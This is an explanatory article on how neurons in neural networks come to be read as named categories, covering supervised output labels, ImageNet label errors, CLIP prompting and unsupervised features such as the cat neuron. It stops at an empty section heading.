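# Naming the Neurons: Pre-defined and Self-determined Categories in Neural Networks

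## What does it mean to read a neuron as a symbol?

A neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers, such as the brightness of each point in a photograph, into another, such as a score for each kind of object the photograph might show. It computes the result through many small units, or neurons, each of which outputs a single number called its activation. People who work with networks routinely read these units as symbols, saying that one unit means "dog" and that another, deeper inside, means "curve" or "deception".

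Some units have names because people listed the categories before training and assigned a unit to each one. Sorting inputs into such categories is called pre-defined classification. In self-determined classification, the categories arise during training without labels, and people look for a word for a unit afterwards, if at all. How far we can trust a unit's name depends a good deal on which kind of classification it came from.

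### Units, weights and training

Units are arranged in layers. The input layer holds the data, the output layer holds the result, and the layers between them are hidden layers. Each connection between two units has a weight, a number that sets how strongly the first affects the second. To get a unit's activation, the program multiplies each incoming activation by the weight on its connection, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed function. The function may be a threshold, which gives 1 if the sum is large enough and 0 otherwise, or a smooth curve that rises from 0 to 1. Marcus (2003), a critic of such networks as models of the mind, points out in the chapter *Multilayer Perceptrons* that hidden units never do more than this calculation.

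Training sets the weights. They start as small random numbers, and the program then adjusts them over many examples. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, described the method, back-propagation. For every example the designer supplies a target value for each output unit, the activation it ought to have. The error to reduce is

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{c}\sum_{j}(y_{j,c}-d_{j,c})^2$$

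where $c$ runs over the examples, $j$ runs over the output units, $y$ is the activation a unit actually has and $d$ is its target. The program works out how much $E$ would change if each weight changed slightly, moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers $E$, and repeats.

The sum over $j$ includes only output units, because the task supplies no $d$ for hidden units. The computer scientist Michael Mozer writes in his lecture slides, "Teacher specifies target outputs, not target hiddens" (Mozer, in *Neural Networks*).

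What a hidden unit gets instead is a correction. For an output unit, the slope of the error is simply $y-d$, the gap between actual and desired. For a hidden unit $i$ it is

$$\frac{\partial E}{\partial y_i}=\sum_j \frac{\partial E}{\partial x_j}\,w_{ji}$$

where $x_j$ is the total input to a unit $j$ in the next layer and $w_{ji}$ is the weight from $i$ to $j$. If an output came out too high and the hidden unit feeds it through a positive weight, the correction favours a lower activation for that hidden unit on that example. No category comes into it. Yet when the corrections have settled which inputs make a hidden unit active, they have settled what it represents, as Rumelhart and colleagues pointed out.

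Their family-tree experiment used 24 people in two families, one English and one Italian, with identically shaped trees. The network had an input unit for each person, an input unit for each of 12 relationships, and an output unit for each person. Given "Colin" and "has-aunt", it had to activate the output units for Colin's two aunts. After training the network with 1,500 passes through 100 of the 104 possible facts, the researchers drew the weights from the person input units to six hidden units. One hidden unit mostly separated English from Italian, another separated the generations, and another separated the branches of the family. The input and output codes don't mark generation or branch, because they give every person a separate unit. The network also got the four held-out facts right, though four is a small test.

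### Names, labels and symbols

Here, a label is the annotation attached to a training example, such as the word "dog" stored with a photograph. A name is the word or description that a person attaches to a unit. Researchers use "label" inconsistently. Marcus uses "labels" for the meanings that programmers give to input and output units, while Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, use "target labels" for the annotations.

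The distinction matters because only labels enter the computation. During training, the program turns each label into a target value, so changing a label changes the error and, in the end, the weights. Removing every name from the diagram would leave the arithmetic unchanged. Marcus grants names an indirect influence, through the way programmers code their data. If the input units stand for sounds, a network will tend to treat "cat" like "cab" and "chat"; if they stand for properties such as having four legs, it will tend to treat "cat" like "dog" and "lion". But that influence comes from the numbers the programmer feeds in.

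"Symbol" is a stronger word than either. A symbol is a discrete token that stands for, or designates, something and that rules can combine with other tokens. According to *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, Newell and Simon's 1975 Turing Award lecture, an expression designates an object if a system that has the expression can affect the object or behave in ways that depend on it. Nothing about a token determines in advance what it designates. An output unit for dogs fits this account of designation fairly well. Its activation depends on dogs, another program can act on it, and any other output unit could have been used for dogs instead.

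Symbol-like combination is harder to find in a network. *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (Harnad, 1990) lists eight conditions for a symbol system. Two of them are that explicit rules combine simple tokens into composite strings based only on the tokens' shapes, and that the whole system, not just one piece of it, can be interpreted systematically. Harnad warned that a thermostat can be described as following the rule "turn on the furnace below 70 degrees" even though it contains no such rule. He argued that networks are similar, because people can interpret their states one at a time, but the states do not combine and recombine under a syntax.

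Harnad also had a more modest notion, identification, which means giving one response, usually an arbitrary one, to a whole class of inputs and so treating them as equivalent in some respect. He called the response a "name". An output unit can do that. So when people read a neuron as a symbol they are mostly claiming less than the strict definition demands. They take the activation as a token for a category and do the combining themselves, for example by writing a rule that flags an answer whenever the "deception" unit is high. (What would make the word the right one is a further, philosophical question.)

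### One unit per concept, or a pattern over many

Reading a neuron as a symbol is easiest if each concept has its own unit. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, in *Distributed Representations*, call this a local representation. In a distributed representation, a pattern of activity over many units stands for each thing, and each unit takes part in the patterns for many things. They understood that theorists like local coding because a single unit is a "handle" that is easy to name. But they also thought the sense of understanding this gives could be illusory, if the network's behavior really depends on the pattern of influences among many units.

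Marcus describes a model of the English past tense that shows how distributed coding saves units. It has 14 input units for the sounds that can begin a syllable, 6 for the middle and 18 for the end. Three active units together represent "bid", and each of them also helps to represent other words. The 38 units can form 1,512 combinations (14 × 6 × 18), each of which would need its own unit in a local code. Each of the 38 units still has a name, such as "b at the start", so the code is local for sounds even though it is distributed for words. Similarly, in the family-tree network, no single hidden unit stood for Colin, but one came close to standing for his generation. Whether a unit "has a concept" therefore depends partly on which concepts one looks for.

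Sometimes there is no natural list of categories, as when units must record a dot's position on a square. A local code divides the square into small cells with one unit each, so 100 units give a ten-by-ten grid. Hinton and colleagues compared this with coarse coding, in which each unit covers a large circle and the circles overlap. A dot then activates many units, and its position is where their circles intersect. For a property with $k$ dimensions, the accuracy of the coarse code grows as $n r^{k-1}$, where $n$ is the number of units and $r$ is the radius of the zones, while the accuracy of the local code grows only as the $k$-th root of $n$. With six dimensions, doubling the radius makes the coarse code 32 times as accurate. Coarse coding fails when many dots are close together, because their activity patterns interfere. Where it works, it gains accuracy by making each unit less specific.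 The best name for any one unit is something like "somewhere in this large region", and the combination of active units gives the precise position.

### Swapping the units, then swapping the names

A very small network shows what the arithmetic determines and what it leaves open. It is one that Marcus uses, with a second output added. Its two inputs are each 0 or 1, and every other unit outputs 1 if its weighted sum is at least 1, and 0 otherwise.

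- Hidden unit A has weights 0.5 and 0.5 from the two inputs.
- Hidden unit B has weights 1 and 1.
- Output 1, with the name "exactly one", has weight −1 from A and 1 from B.
- Output 2, with the name "both", has weight 1 from A and 0 from B.

| Input 1 | Input 2 | A | B | "exactly one" | "both" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
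| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A is on when both inputs are on, and B is on when at least one is.

We can now exchange the hidden units. A gets the incoming weights 1 and 1, and B gets 0.5 and 0.5. We also exchange their outgoing weights, so that output 1 has weight 1 from A and −1 from B, and output 2 has 0 from A and 1 from B. The columns for A and B trade places, and both output columns stay the same. If we exchanged only the incoming weights, "exactly one" would never come on, and "both" would come on whenever either input did.

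Hidden units can be reordered in the same way in a network of any size. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) writes the output of a hidden layer as $\sum_j \mathbf{a}_j\,\sigma(\mathbf{w}_j^{\top}\mathbf{x}+b_j)$, where $\mathbf{w}_j$ and $b_j$ are the incoming weights and bias of hidden unit $j$, $\sigma$ is its fixed function and $\mathbf{a}_j$ holds its outgoing weights. Each hidden unit contributes one term, and the order of the terms does not change the sum. A layer of $n$ units therefore has $n!$ equivalent orderings, and a network has at least the product of these numbers over its hidden layers, as *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) notes. The little network above has two. For a three-layer network 512 units wide, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, estimate about $10^{3498}$, compared with about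 $10^{82}$ atoms in the observable universe. They add that only the random seed determines which of these orderings training arrives at.

A hidden unit's scale and sign can be arbitrary, like its position. With some activation functions, multiplying a unit's incoming weights by three and dividing its outgoing weights by three changes nothing downstream. With tanh, a curve that runs from −1 to 1, Zhao and colleagues show that one can also reverse the sign of every weight into and out of a unit. A unit that was strongly positive for some class of inputs then becomes strongly negative for it. So calling a hidden unit "on" means little until someone has checked where its activation goes. Designers can remove some of this freedom. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) covers networks in which each hidden unit lacks a different set of connections, so that no two units can trade places as they can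 in ordinary layers.

If we next restore the weights and swap only the names of the outputs, so that output 1 is "both" and output 2 is "exactly one", the weights and activations stay the same. But a reader would now misinterpret the outputs, because inputs 1 and 0 switch on the unit named "both". To make the new names true, someone would have to swap the targets too and retrain the network, which would change the weights.

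A writer can also swap the names of the two hidden units by mistake without changing the function the network computes. Marcus explains that his first hidden unit computes AND and his second computes OR, then reverses them in a parenthesis a line later.

### Four ways for a unit and a name to meet

A unit may have a name from the start, get one later, or never get one. Training may or may not include labels for that name. Four cases matter in practice.

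1. **Named, and trained on labels for that name.** These are the output units of an ordinary classifier. Science on Stage's *alternative network two layers*, a teaching page, describes image networks with up to 1,000 output neurons, one per class. Training pushes each towards 1 for its own class and towards 0 for the others (a "one-hot" target).

2. **Neither named nor given labels.** Most hidden units stay here for good. Rumelhart and colleagues trained a network with two hidden units to detect whether a row of six binary inputs was mirror-symmetric. For each of the 56 asymmetrical rows, exactly one of the two comes on, and reversing the row turns on the other, so each has a class of 28 rows. The class is perfectly definite and does necessary work, but no everyday word covers it.

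3. **Named beforehand, but given no labels.** A designer may assign a hidden unit to a concept before training (a concept unit) and then supply targets for the final outputs alone. The little network shows the danger. Reserve A for "both" and B for "at least one", train on the outputs, and the exchanged version has exactly the same error. If the random starting weights favour neither unit, the name "both" is as likely to land on the wrong unit as on the right one.

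4. **Named after training.** "Generation" and "branch of the family" came about this way: the researchers looked at the weights of finished hidden units and found words for them. No target ever held the units to those words, and the fit can be loose. The unit for English versus Italian was, in the paper's own phrase, only "primarily concerned" with that difference.

Measuring the finished network does not always distinguish the cases. In the table above, hidden unit A and the output "both" have the same activation in every row. The output got its category from targets that somebody wrote down, while A got it because computing the other output required it. "Both" is a fair name for A only because someone checked all four rows.

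## How does an output neuron get its name?

In a supervised classifier, each output unit takes its name from a numbered list of categories written before training. The best-studied list belongs to ImageNet, a collection of photographs whose categories come from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. The version researchers usually train on has 1,000 categories, about 1.28 million training images, and 50,000 validation images kept aside for testing.

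*Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) reports that about 49,000 crowd workers labelled ImageNet. According to *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020), the builders searched the internet for images of a category and then asked workers whether that category was present. Each proposed label therefore came from the search query, and the workers accepted or rejected it instead of choosing one from a thousand.

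### From scores to a correction

Take a classifier with three output units, for cats, dogs and rabbits. Given a photograph, its last layer produces the scores 2, 1 and 0. A function called softmax turns the scores $o_j$ into probabilities:

$$p_j=\frac{e^{o_j}}{\sum_k e^{o_k}}$$

The exponentials are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which add up to 11.107, so the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The classifier predicts "cat".

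Suppose the label is "dog". The program turns it into the one-hot target $y=(0,1,0)$ and computes the cross-entropy, which modern classifiers generally use in place of squared error:

$$L=-\sum_j y_j\log p_j$$

Only the second target is above zero, so $L=-\log 0.245\approx 1.41$. It would be 0 if the classifier had given "dog" a probability of 1. To get the slope, *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) substitutes softmax into the cross-entropy, which gives $L=\log\sum_k e^{o_k}-\sum_j y_j o_j$. The derivative of the first term with respect to $o_j$ is $p_j$, and that of the second is $y_j$, so

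$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial o_j}=p_j-y_j$$

| Output unit | Score | Probability | Target | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ("cat") | 2 | 0.665 | 0 | 0.665 |
| 2 ("dog") | 1 | 0.245 | 1 | −0.755 |
| 3 ("rabbit") | 0 | 0.090 | 0 | 0.090 |

Training moves against the gradient, so it raises the second score and lowers the other two. If the program could subtract the whole gradient from the scores, they would become 1.335, 1.755 and −0.090, and the probability of "dog" would rise to 0.55. In practice it changes the scores only a little at a time, through the weights.

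The three gradients add up to zero, so the units compete. Adding 10 to every score would not change the probabilities. The second unit's probability therefore means something like "dog rather than cat or rabbit", and it would change if the list of categories did.

### The table of names

The word "dog" appears nowhere in this arithmetic. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, note that most image datasets store a numeric id with each image and keep a separate file that maps ids to English names. Two datasets, one of flowers and one of German traffic signs, seem to have come without that file. A network can learn to sort flowers from such data perfectly well, but nobody could read its answers without working out the names first. (Radford reports learning more about flowers and traffic signs than he had anticipated.)

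Even ImageNet's table does not match words to categories one for one. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, point out that classes 134 and 517 are both called "crane", one for the bird and the other for the machine. The training targets distinguish them, so only a person reading the table would confuse them. Conversely, "laptop" and "notebook" have separate units, although Beyer and colleagues could see no real difference between the two groups of images.

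### What the unit estimates

Suppose the training set has many photographs of portable computers that the network cannot distinguish, 70% labeled "laptop" and 30% "notebook". Averaged over these images, the gradient for the "laptop" unit is $p-0.7$, where $p$ is the unit's probability, so training stops changing $p$ when it reaches 0.7. For any group of similar inputs, the error is lowest when each unit's probability equals its label's share of the group.

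Training therefore only supports reading the name "laptop" as meaning that the unit estimates how likely the labelling procedure was to attach "laptop" to an input like the one it receives. This is weaker than detecting laptops, though the two are equivalent if the labels are correct and complete and new inputs resemble the training data. Those conditions often roughly hold, but sometimes they fail badly.

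Northcutt and colleagues measured how often labels are wrong in ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio. They used trained models to flag examples whose labels looked doubtful, then showed every flagged example to five crowd workers, except in the two largest sets, where they used a small random sample. An example counted as an error if fewer than three workers saw the given label in it. The average error rate was at least 3.3%, and the rates ranged from 0.15% for handwritten digits to about 10% for a set of quick sketches. Workers confirmed errors in 2,916 of ImageNet's 5,440 flagged images, and these errors make up about 6% of the validation set.

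Experts then reviewed a sample that included unflagged images and rejected the label on 16% of those, which brought the ImageNet estimate close to 20%. But for over half of that 16%, the given label and an alternative both applied, so the 20% includes incomplete labels as well as wrong ones.

Networks may learn labelling mistakes from their training data. Northcutt and colleagues compared 34 trained networks on the 1,428 ImageNet images for which workers had agreed on a label different from the original. NASNet, a large network, ranked first on the original labels and 29th on the corrected ones, while ResNet-18, a small one, rose from last to first. None of the networks had trained on these images, so the larger ones may have learned regular patterns of mislabelling from the training set. I would treat the size of the reversal with caution.

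ResNet-50 flagged the images, and an image entered this group only if workers accepted the label that ResNet-50's predictions suggested. That selection favours networks similar to ResNet-50, which itself rose to second place. On the whole test set, removing the errors barely changed the ranking.

### Re-labelling ImageNet

Beyer and colleagues collected new labels for the validation set. They used a group of image networks to propose labels, kept the original label wherever all the networks agreed with it, and sent the other 24,889 images to human raters. Five raters judged each image against up to eight candidate labels at once, so they could compare "quill" with "feather boa" instead of considering "quill" alone. An answer counted as correct if it matched any of the image's accepted labels.

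The original labels scored 90.02% by this measure. Two networks trained with ImageNet labels did slightly better, at 90.55% and 90.54%. This is possible because a network that estimates the usual label for a kind of image can average out scattered mistakes, though not mistakes that annotators make regularly.

Photographs with several valid labels gave a more direct test. A picture of a desktop computer usually shows a monitor and a keyboard too, and ImageNet has categories for all of them. Picking at random among the valid labels would match the original "desktop computer" label 29.9% of the time, but two of the best networks matched it 71.1% of the time. They had evidently learned something about which of several correct labels the dataset would use. Part of this could be a sensible rule, such as choosing the most prominent object, but that still goes beyond recognizing what is in the picture.

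In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026), Volkov, Kisel and colleagues in Prague re-annotated the whole validation set from scratch. They trained seven annotators, who drew a box around each object that stood out and could revise the class definitions as they went. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, 33.3% of the images needed more than one label, and 3.8% showed nothing from the list of 1,000 categories. The 12% includes the images with nothing from the list but excludes those whose label was correct but incomplete, which helps explain why it is lower than the earlier 20%.

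Their results also differed with how the networks were trained. EVA-02, a classifier trained on ImageNet's labels, scored 96.9% on single-label images where the old and new labels agreed, and GPT-5.4, a general model that takes images and text, scored 80.9%. Where the labels disagreed, EVA-02 fell to 35.6% and GPT-5.4 to 46.1%. One would expect this pattern if EVA-02's output units followed the labelling procedure. However, these images are hard for every model, and in the final round of checking the annotators could see suggestions from models of GPT-5.4's general type, which may have tilted the new labels slightly in its favour.

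Recent audits found similar problems in other datasets. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) reports 8.0% more objects in the training images of Pascal VOC, a well-regarded dataset, than the original annotations include. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimates that 36% of the labels in ImageNet-Hard, a collection of difficult images, are wrong, or 44% after a correction. People who collect images on which networks seem to fail will also collect mislabeled images that the networks classified correctly.

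### Training on random labels

An output unit can match its training labels perfectly without learning a category that applies to new examples. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, then again with a random label on every image. One network reached 100% accuracy on the training images both times. On test images, it scored 85.75% after training on the true labels and 9.78% after training on the random ones, about the same as guessing. On ImageNet, a network reached 95.20% training accuracy on more than a million randomly labeled images.

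After such training, the "dog" unit responds to training images that have only the label "dog" in common. The name is accurate for the training set but useless for new images. Training accuracy is therefore very weak evidence that a name is right. Accuracy on new images is better evidence, although the labels on those images usually come from the same procedure.

The experiment also showed that networks can fit almost anything. Names learned from true labels therefore can't carry over to new images simply because networks fit only simple patterns, which are likely to be real. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) addresses why networks this flexible normally generalize well from true labels.

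Hidden units can learn something useful even when the output names are meaningless. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) reports that training networks on random labels sometimes helped when they were later trained on new images with real labels. In other conditions, the random-label training hurt them because the later layers had become too specialized.

### Inputs that belong to none of the categories

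If the three-way classifier is given a photograph of a teapot, it will still divide a probability of 1 among cat, dog and rabbit, because it has no unit for "none of these". *COMBOOD* (2026) formally states the usual remedy, which is that the system should return both the chosen category and a separate score indicating whether the input resembles the training data.

The simplest score is the highest softmax probability. It tends to be lower for unfamiliar inputs, as *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) explains, so a program can reject anything below a threshold. However, *VOLTA* (2026) cites a 2020 result by Liu and colleagues that softmax confidence can be arbitrarily high for such inputs. For example, if a teapot produced the scores 20, 10 and 0, the softmax formula would give "cat" a probability of 0.99995.

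Softmax also discards the overall level of the scores, which could help detect unfamiliar inputs. The scores 2, 1, 0 and the scores −8, −9, −10 give identical probabilities, although each score in the second set is 10 lower. *Face-trace* (2026) lists alternatives that use the raw scores, including the largest score and the "energy", usually defined as $-\log\sum_k e^{o_k}$. The energy is −2.41 for the first set and 7.59 for the second, and a higher energy suggests an unfamiliar input.

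Another option is to drop the competition between units. Beyer and colleagues trained networks in which each output unit made its own yes-or-no decision, so several could be high together. All of them could also be low, which can be read as "none of these", but this result is not guaranteed for a teapot if training included no such images. As *Face-trace* notes, the rejected inputs may come from several unseen categories, and grouping them takes a further step.

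### Tokens as names

A language model is also a classifier. Its categories are tokens, which are pieces of text such as whole words, parts of words and punctuation marks. A program called a tokenizer fixes the vocabulary of tokens before training, and the last layer has one output unit for each token. Given some text, the model uses softmax to assign every token a probability of coming next. The target is the token that actually came next. The cross-entropy and its gradient are the same as before.

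No annotator has to label anything here, because the next token in the text is the label. The target for the "dog" unit is 1 exactly when the next token is "dog". The name "dog" is therefore about as secure as a unit's name can be when it refers to a piece of text, but much less secure when it refers to an animal, since the unit estimates whether the text continues with that word, and the text may be a joke, a lie or a recipe for hot dogs. Many vocabularies also have separate entries for "dog", "Dog" and "dog" with a space before it, so one concept has several units. Conversely, if "crane" is a single token, one unit covers both the bird and the machine.

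Developers usually train chat models further, for instance by rewarding good answers. After that, a token's probability no longer simply estimates how ordinary text would continue, but the token attached to each unit stays the same. (Researchers also use the vocabulary to read hidden layers, which is a less secure use of the same names.)

To classify images with a model that answers in text, people have to match its answers to categories. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) gave several models all 1,000 ImageNet names and asked them to choose one for each image. Some answers were not on the list. LLaVA-OneVision scored 43.4% when the researchers counted those answers as wrong, and 52.7% when they used a text-encoding network to match each one to the listed name closest in meaning. The model's answers were the same in both cases,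 so a good part of its measured skill depended on how the researchers matched its words to the categories.

### Names supplied at the time of use

The model CLIP has no fixed list of categories. It consists of an image network and a text network, each of which turns its input into a vector (a list of numbers). Radford and colleagues at OpenAI trained both networks on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. For each batch of $N$ pairs, training raised the similarity between the image and text vectors of the $N$ true pairs and lowered it for the $N^2-N$ mismatched pairs.

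To make a classifier with CLIP, a user writes category names. The text network turns each name into a vector, and the program compares the image's vector with each name vector and applies softmax to the similarities. Radford and colleagues point out that the name vectors act as the weights of an output layer. In effect, the user creates an output unit by typing its name. CLIP reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet this way, which matched an early ResNet-50 trained on all 1.28 million labelled images.

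Changing a category's name doesn't affect the calculations in an ordinary classifier, but it changes the weights in CLIP. For example, "boxer" in a dataset of pets means a breed of dog, but the word alone is ambiguous, so the text network may produce a vector closer to the athlete. Adding "a type of pet" to the description helped. On ImageNet, putting each name into the sentence "A photo of a …" raised accuracy by 1.3 percentage points, and averaging over 80 different phrasings added another 3.5.

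The choice of the other names matters as well. Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Evaluating CLIP* with 10,000 photographs of faces. Their list combined categories for race and gender with some that should never have applied, such as "animal" and "criminal". CLIP put 29.5% of the people aged 10 to 19 into the crime-related or non-human categories. When the researchers added the category "child", the figure fell to 14.7%. For people over 70, it fell only from 10.4% to 9.4%. The photographs, the network and the name "criminal" had not changed, but "child" was now a better match for many of the young people CLIP had put into the offensive categories.

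## What categories does a network form when nobody specifies them?

The output units described so far all stood for items on a list that somebody wrote, though with CLIP they wrote it only when they needed it. Nobody writes such a list for the hidden units of a supervised network, and a network trained without labels may have no named outputs. Both kinds of network still divide their inputs into groups. Some of these groups fit a familiar word well and others fit no word. People influence nearly all of them indirectly, by choosing the data, input codes and number of units.

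### The family trees

*Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (Hinton, 1986) describes the family-tree network more fully than Rumelhart and colleagues did. Each training fact consisted of a person, a relationship and a relative. The person input units fed one group of six hidden units, and the relationship input units fed another group of six. Both groups fed a layer of 12 hidden units, followed by a layer of six and then the output units.

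Hinton thought the codes made sense because some ways of dividing people make the facts easier to express. If a unit separates the generations, for example, the network can use one rule for every married couple, because spouses belong to the same generation. The small number of units doesn't explain why the codes made sense, because six units that are each on or off can form 64 patterns, more than enough to give 24 people arbitrary codes.

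One of the six units for people encoded nationality. Most of the others did not, so each English person had almost the same code as the Italian in the same position. The unit for generation had an intermediate activation for the middle generation.

None of the six units for the first person encoded that person's sex, which is probably the first thing most people would have looked for. Hinton thought this was because words such as "aunt" already determine the sex of the answer, so the first person's sex adds nothing. One of the six units for relationships only predicted the sex of the answer. He expected that including a relationship such as "spouse" would have made the network more likely to encode the first person's sex.

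Hinton trained the network twice, from different random weights. It got all four held-out facts right in one run and three in the other. Simple association between inputs and outputs could not have produced these correct answers, because the person in each test question had never appeared with the correct answer during training. In every test the network also slightly activated the matching person in the other family, as one would expect if the two families shared a code.

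The units were readable partly because Hinton shrank every weight by 0.2% after each update, so weights that did little to reduce the error ended up near zero. He also suggested describing a unit by listing the people who activate it, which avoids arguing about whether the network understands a word like "old".

### Vowels and consonants in NETtalk

Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987), in *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, trained a network called NETtalk to turn spelling into speech sounds. It received seven letters at a time and had to produce the sound of the middle one. It had 203 input units, 80 hidden units and 26 output units with pre-defined meanings. Twenty-one of the output units stood for features of articulation, such as "voiced" or "nasal", and the other five encoded stress and syllable boundaries.

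The researchers trained this network on the 1,000 most common English words until it got 95% of the sounds right. They then computed the average activation of each of the 80 hidden units for each of 79 letter-to-sound pairs, such as "c" with its hard sound. A clustering program grouped the pairs with the most similar activations step by step. The largest division completely separated vowels from consonants. Below that, the vowels grouped mainly by letter, while the consonants grouped more by sound.

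The division was a property of the 80 units together. Sejnowski and Rosenberg found one unit that responded only to vowels, but most units took part in several regularities, and about a fifth of them were highly active for any given letter. (Networks with other starting weights produced nearly the same grouping, though the researchers could not match individual units between them.)

Nobody gave the hidden units the category "vowel", but the output targets already distinguished vowels from other letters. For a vowel, the five stress units encoded how strongly to stress it, and for any other letter they encoded an arrow pointing towards the stressed vowel.

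A later analysis, *Revealing the Structure of NETtalk's Internal Representations*, reduced this problem by coding the sounds without articulatory features. Vowels and consonants still formed the main division. The hidden activity also arranged the vowels by height and place of articulation, which describe the position of the tongue. The analysis found that much of this arrangement was already present in how English spells its vowels, so the hidden units had picked up a real regularity in the data.

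In *Learning the hidden structure of speech*, some networks that were trained on sounds without external labels developed units for vowels and consonants, as well as units sensitive to features that have no standard place in phonetics.

### How sorting changes distances

People see two shades of yellow as more alike than a yellow and a green, even if the wavelengths in each pair differ by the same amount. Psychologists call this categorical perception. Harnad, Hanson and Lubin (1991), in *Categorical Perception and the Evolution of Supervised Learning in Neural Nets*, looked for the same effect in hidden units.

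They used eight "lines" of increasing length, each a pattern over eight input units. In one code, line 4 was 1 1 1 1 0 0 0 0, and in another it was 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 0. They first trained a network to reproduce its input as its output, and measured the distance between each pair of lines $X$ and $Y$ as

$$d(X,Y)=\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-y_i)^2}$$

where $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the activations of hidden unit $i$ for the two lines. They then added an output unit that had to separate lines 1–4 from lines 5–8, trained the network on both tasks, and measured the distances again.

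Distances within each category shrank and distances between categories grew with all six input codes the researchers tried. The effect appeared with 3 to 12 hidden units, so squeezing the data through a few units can't explain it. It was already present when a network first separated the categories. When the researchers compared separately trained networks instead of the same network before and after, the effect was much weaker and was absent with some codes.

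The explanation is geometrical. The three hidden units represent each line as a point in a cube whose sides run from 0 to 1. Learning to reproduce the input pushes the points far apart, often into the corners. The new output unit can only separate points that lie on opposite sides of a plane, so some points have to move. Back-propagation pushes hardest on those near the plane. Lines 3 and 4 differ by one step, as do lines 4 and 5, but training pushes 4 and 5 apart because the boundary lies between them.

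In *Learned Categorical Perception in Neural Nets*, Harnad, Hanson and Lubin (1995) found the same pattern with 12 lines and three categories. They also trained networks on only the first and last line of each category and tested them on the lines in between. The networks sorted the untrained lines correctly when the input code gave similar patterns to similar lines, but not when the code was arbitrary.

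A hidden layer can reflect the labels given to the outputs. If someone trains a network to tell cats from dogs and then finds that its hidden activity separates them, that is not independent evidence that cats and dogs are natural groups. Training without labels is a better test of whether they are.

### Competition between units

Competitive learning is one of the simplest ways to form categories without labels. Each unit $j$ has a list of weights $\mathbf{w}_j$ as long as the input $\mathbf{x}$. For each input, the program finds the unit $k$ whose weights are closest to it and moves only that unit:

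$$\mathbf{w}_k \leftarrow \mathbf{w}_k+\eta\,(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{w}_k)$$

The learning rate $\eta$ is a fraction between 0 and 1. Suppose the inputs are single numbers, two units have weights 2 and 8, and $\eta$ is 0.5. An input of 3 is closer to 2, so the first unit moves to 2.5. An input of 9 then moves the second unit to 8.5. With a small learning rate, each unit settles near the average of the inputs it wins. Its category is every input closer to its weights than to any other unit's.

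The designer still decides how many categories there can be. The inputs 0, 1, 10, 11, 20 and 21 form three obvious pairs, but with only two units, at least one category will mix numbers from different pairs. The starting weights help determine which numbers are grouped together. A unit that starts too far from every input may never win, and so never learn.

In a self-organising map, which the Finnish researcher Teuvo Kohonen developed in the early 1980s, the units sit on a grid and the winner's neighbours move as well:

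$$\mathbf{w}_j \leftarrow \mathbf{w}_j+\eta\,h(j,k)\,(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{w}_j)$$

Here $h(j,k)$ is 1 for the winner and falls towards 0 for units farther away on the grid, and the program usually narrows the neighbourhood as training goes on. Nearby units come to respond to similar inputs, so people can name whole regions by checking where labelled examples land. A unit's position is therefore meaningful, unlike in an ordinary hidden layer, although the whole map may come out rotated or mirrored.

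### The cat neuron

The "cat neuron" is the best-known unit that formed its category without labels. In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) trained a nine-layer network with a billion connections for three days on 1,000 machines, using 10 million still images, each from a different YouTube video. The network was trained to reconstruct its input from its hidden activations, with a penalty that pushed most hidden units toward zero.

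After training, the researchers tested each unit as a detector for faces, human bodies and cat faces. They tried 20 thresholds for each unit and kept the best accuracy. The cat test set had 10,000 cat faces and 18,409 random images from ImageNet, so always answering "not a cat" would score 64.8%. They built the other two test sets with the same proportions.

| Detector | Faces | Human bodies | Cat faces |
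|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering "no" | 64.8% | 64.8% | 64.8% |
| Best unit before training | 67.0% | 66.5% | 66.0% |
| Best of 100,000 image patches used as templates | 74.0% | 68.1% | 67.8% |
| Best unit after training | 81.7% | 76.8% | 74.6% |

(The paper's text gives 74.8% for cats.) Le and colleagues used the labelled test images to choose the best unit and its threshold, which raises the scores a little. But they chose the best untrained unit in the same way, and its accuracy was barely above chance, so selection explains only a small part of the result.

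Still, the cat neuron was not a very good cat detector. A detector that always answered "no" would make 10,000 mistakes on the cat test, and the best unit made about 7,200. Most of the other images were easy to distinguish from cats, so the test doesn't show how the unit would respond to a fox. The name "cat neuron" is reasonable if it means that cat faces tend to activate the unit more than random objects do.

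In a further experiment, the researchers used a face-detection program to remove every training image that contained a face, then trained the network again. The best unit's accuracy on faces fell from 81.7% to 72.5%, slightly below the best template. The face unit therefore depended on the many faces in the original training images, even though none of them were labeled.

### Networks that train on their own clusters

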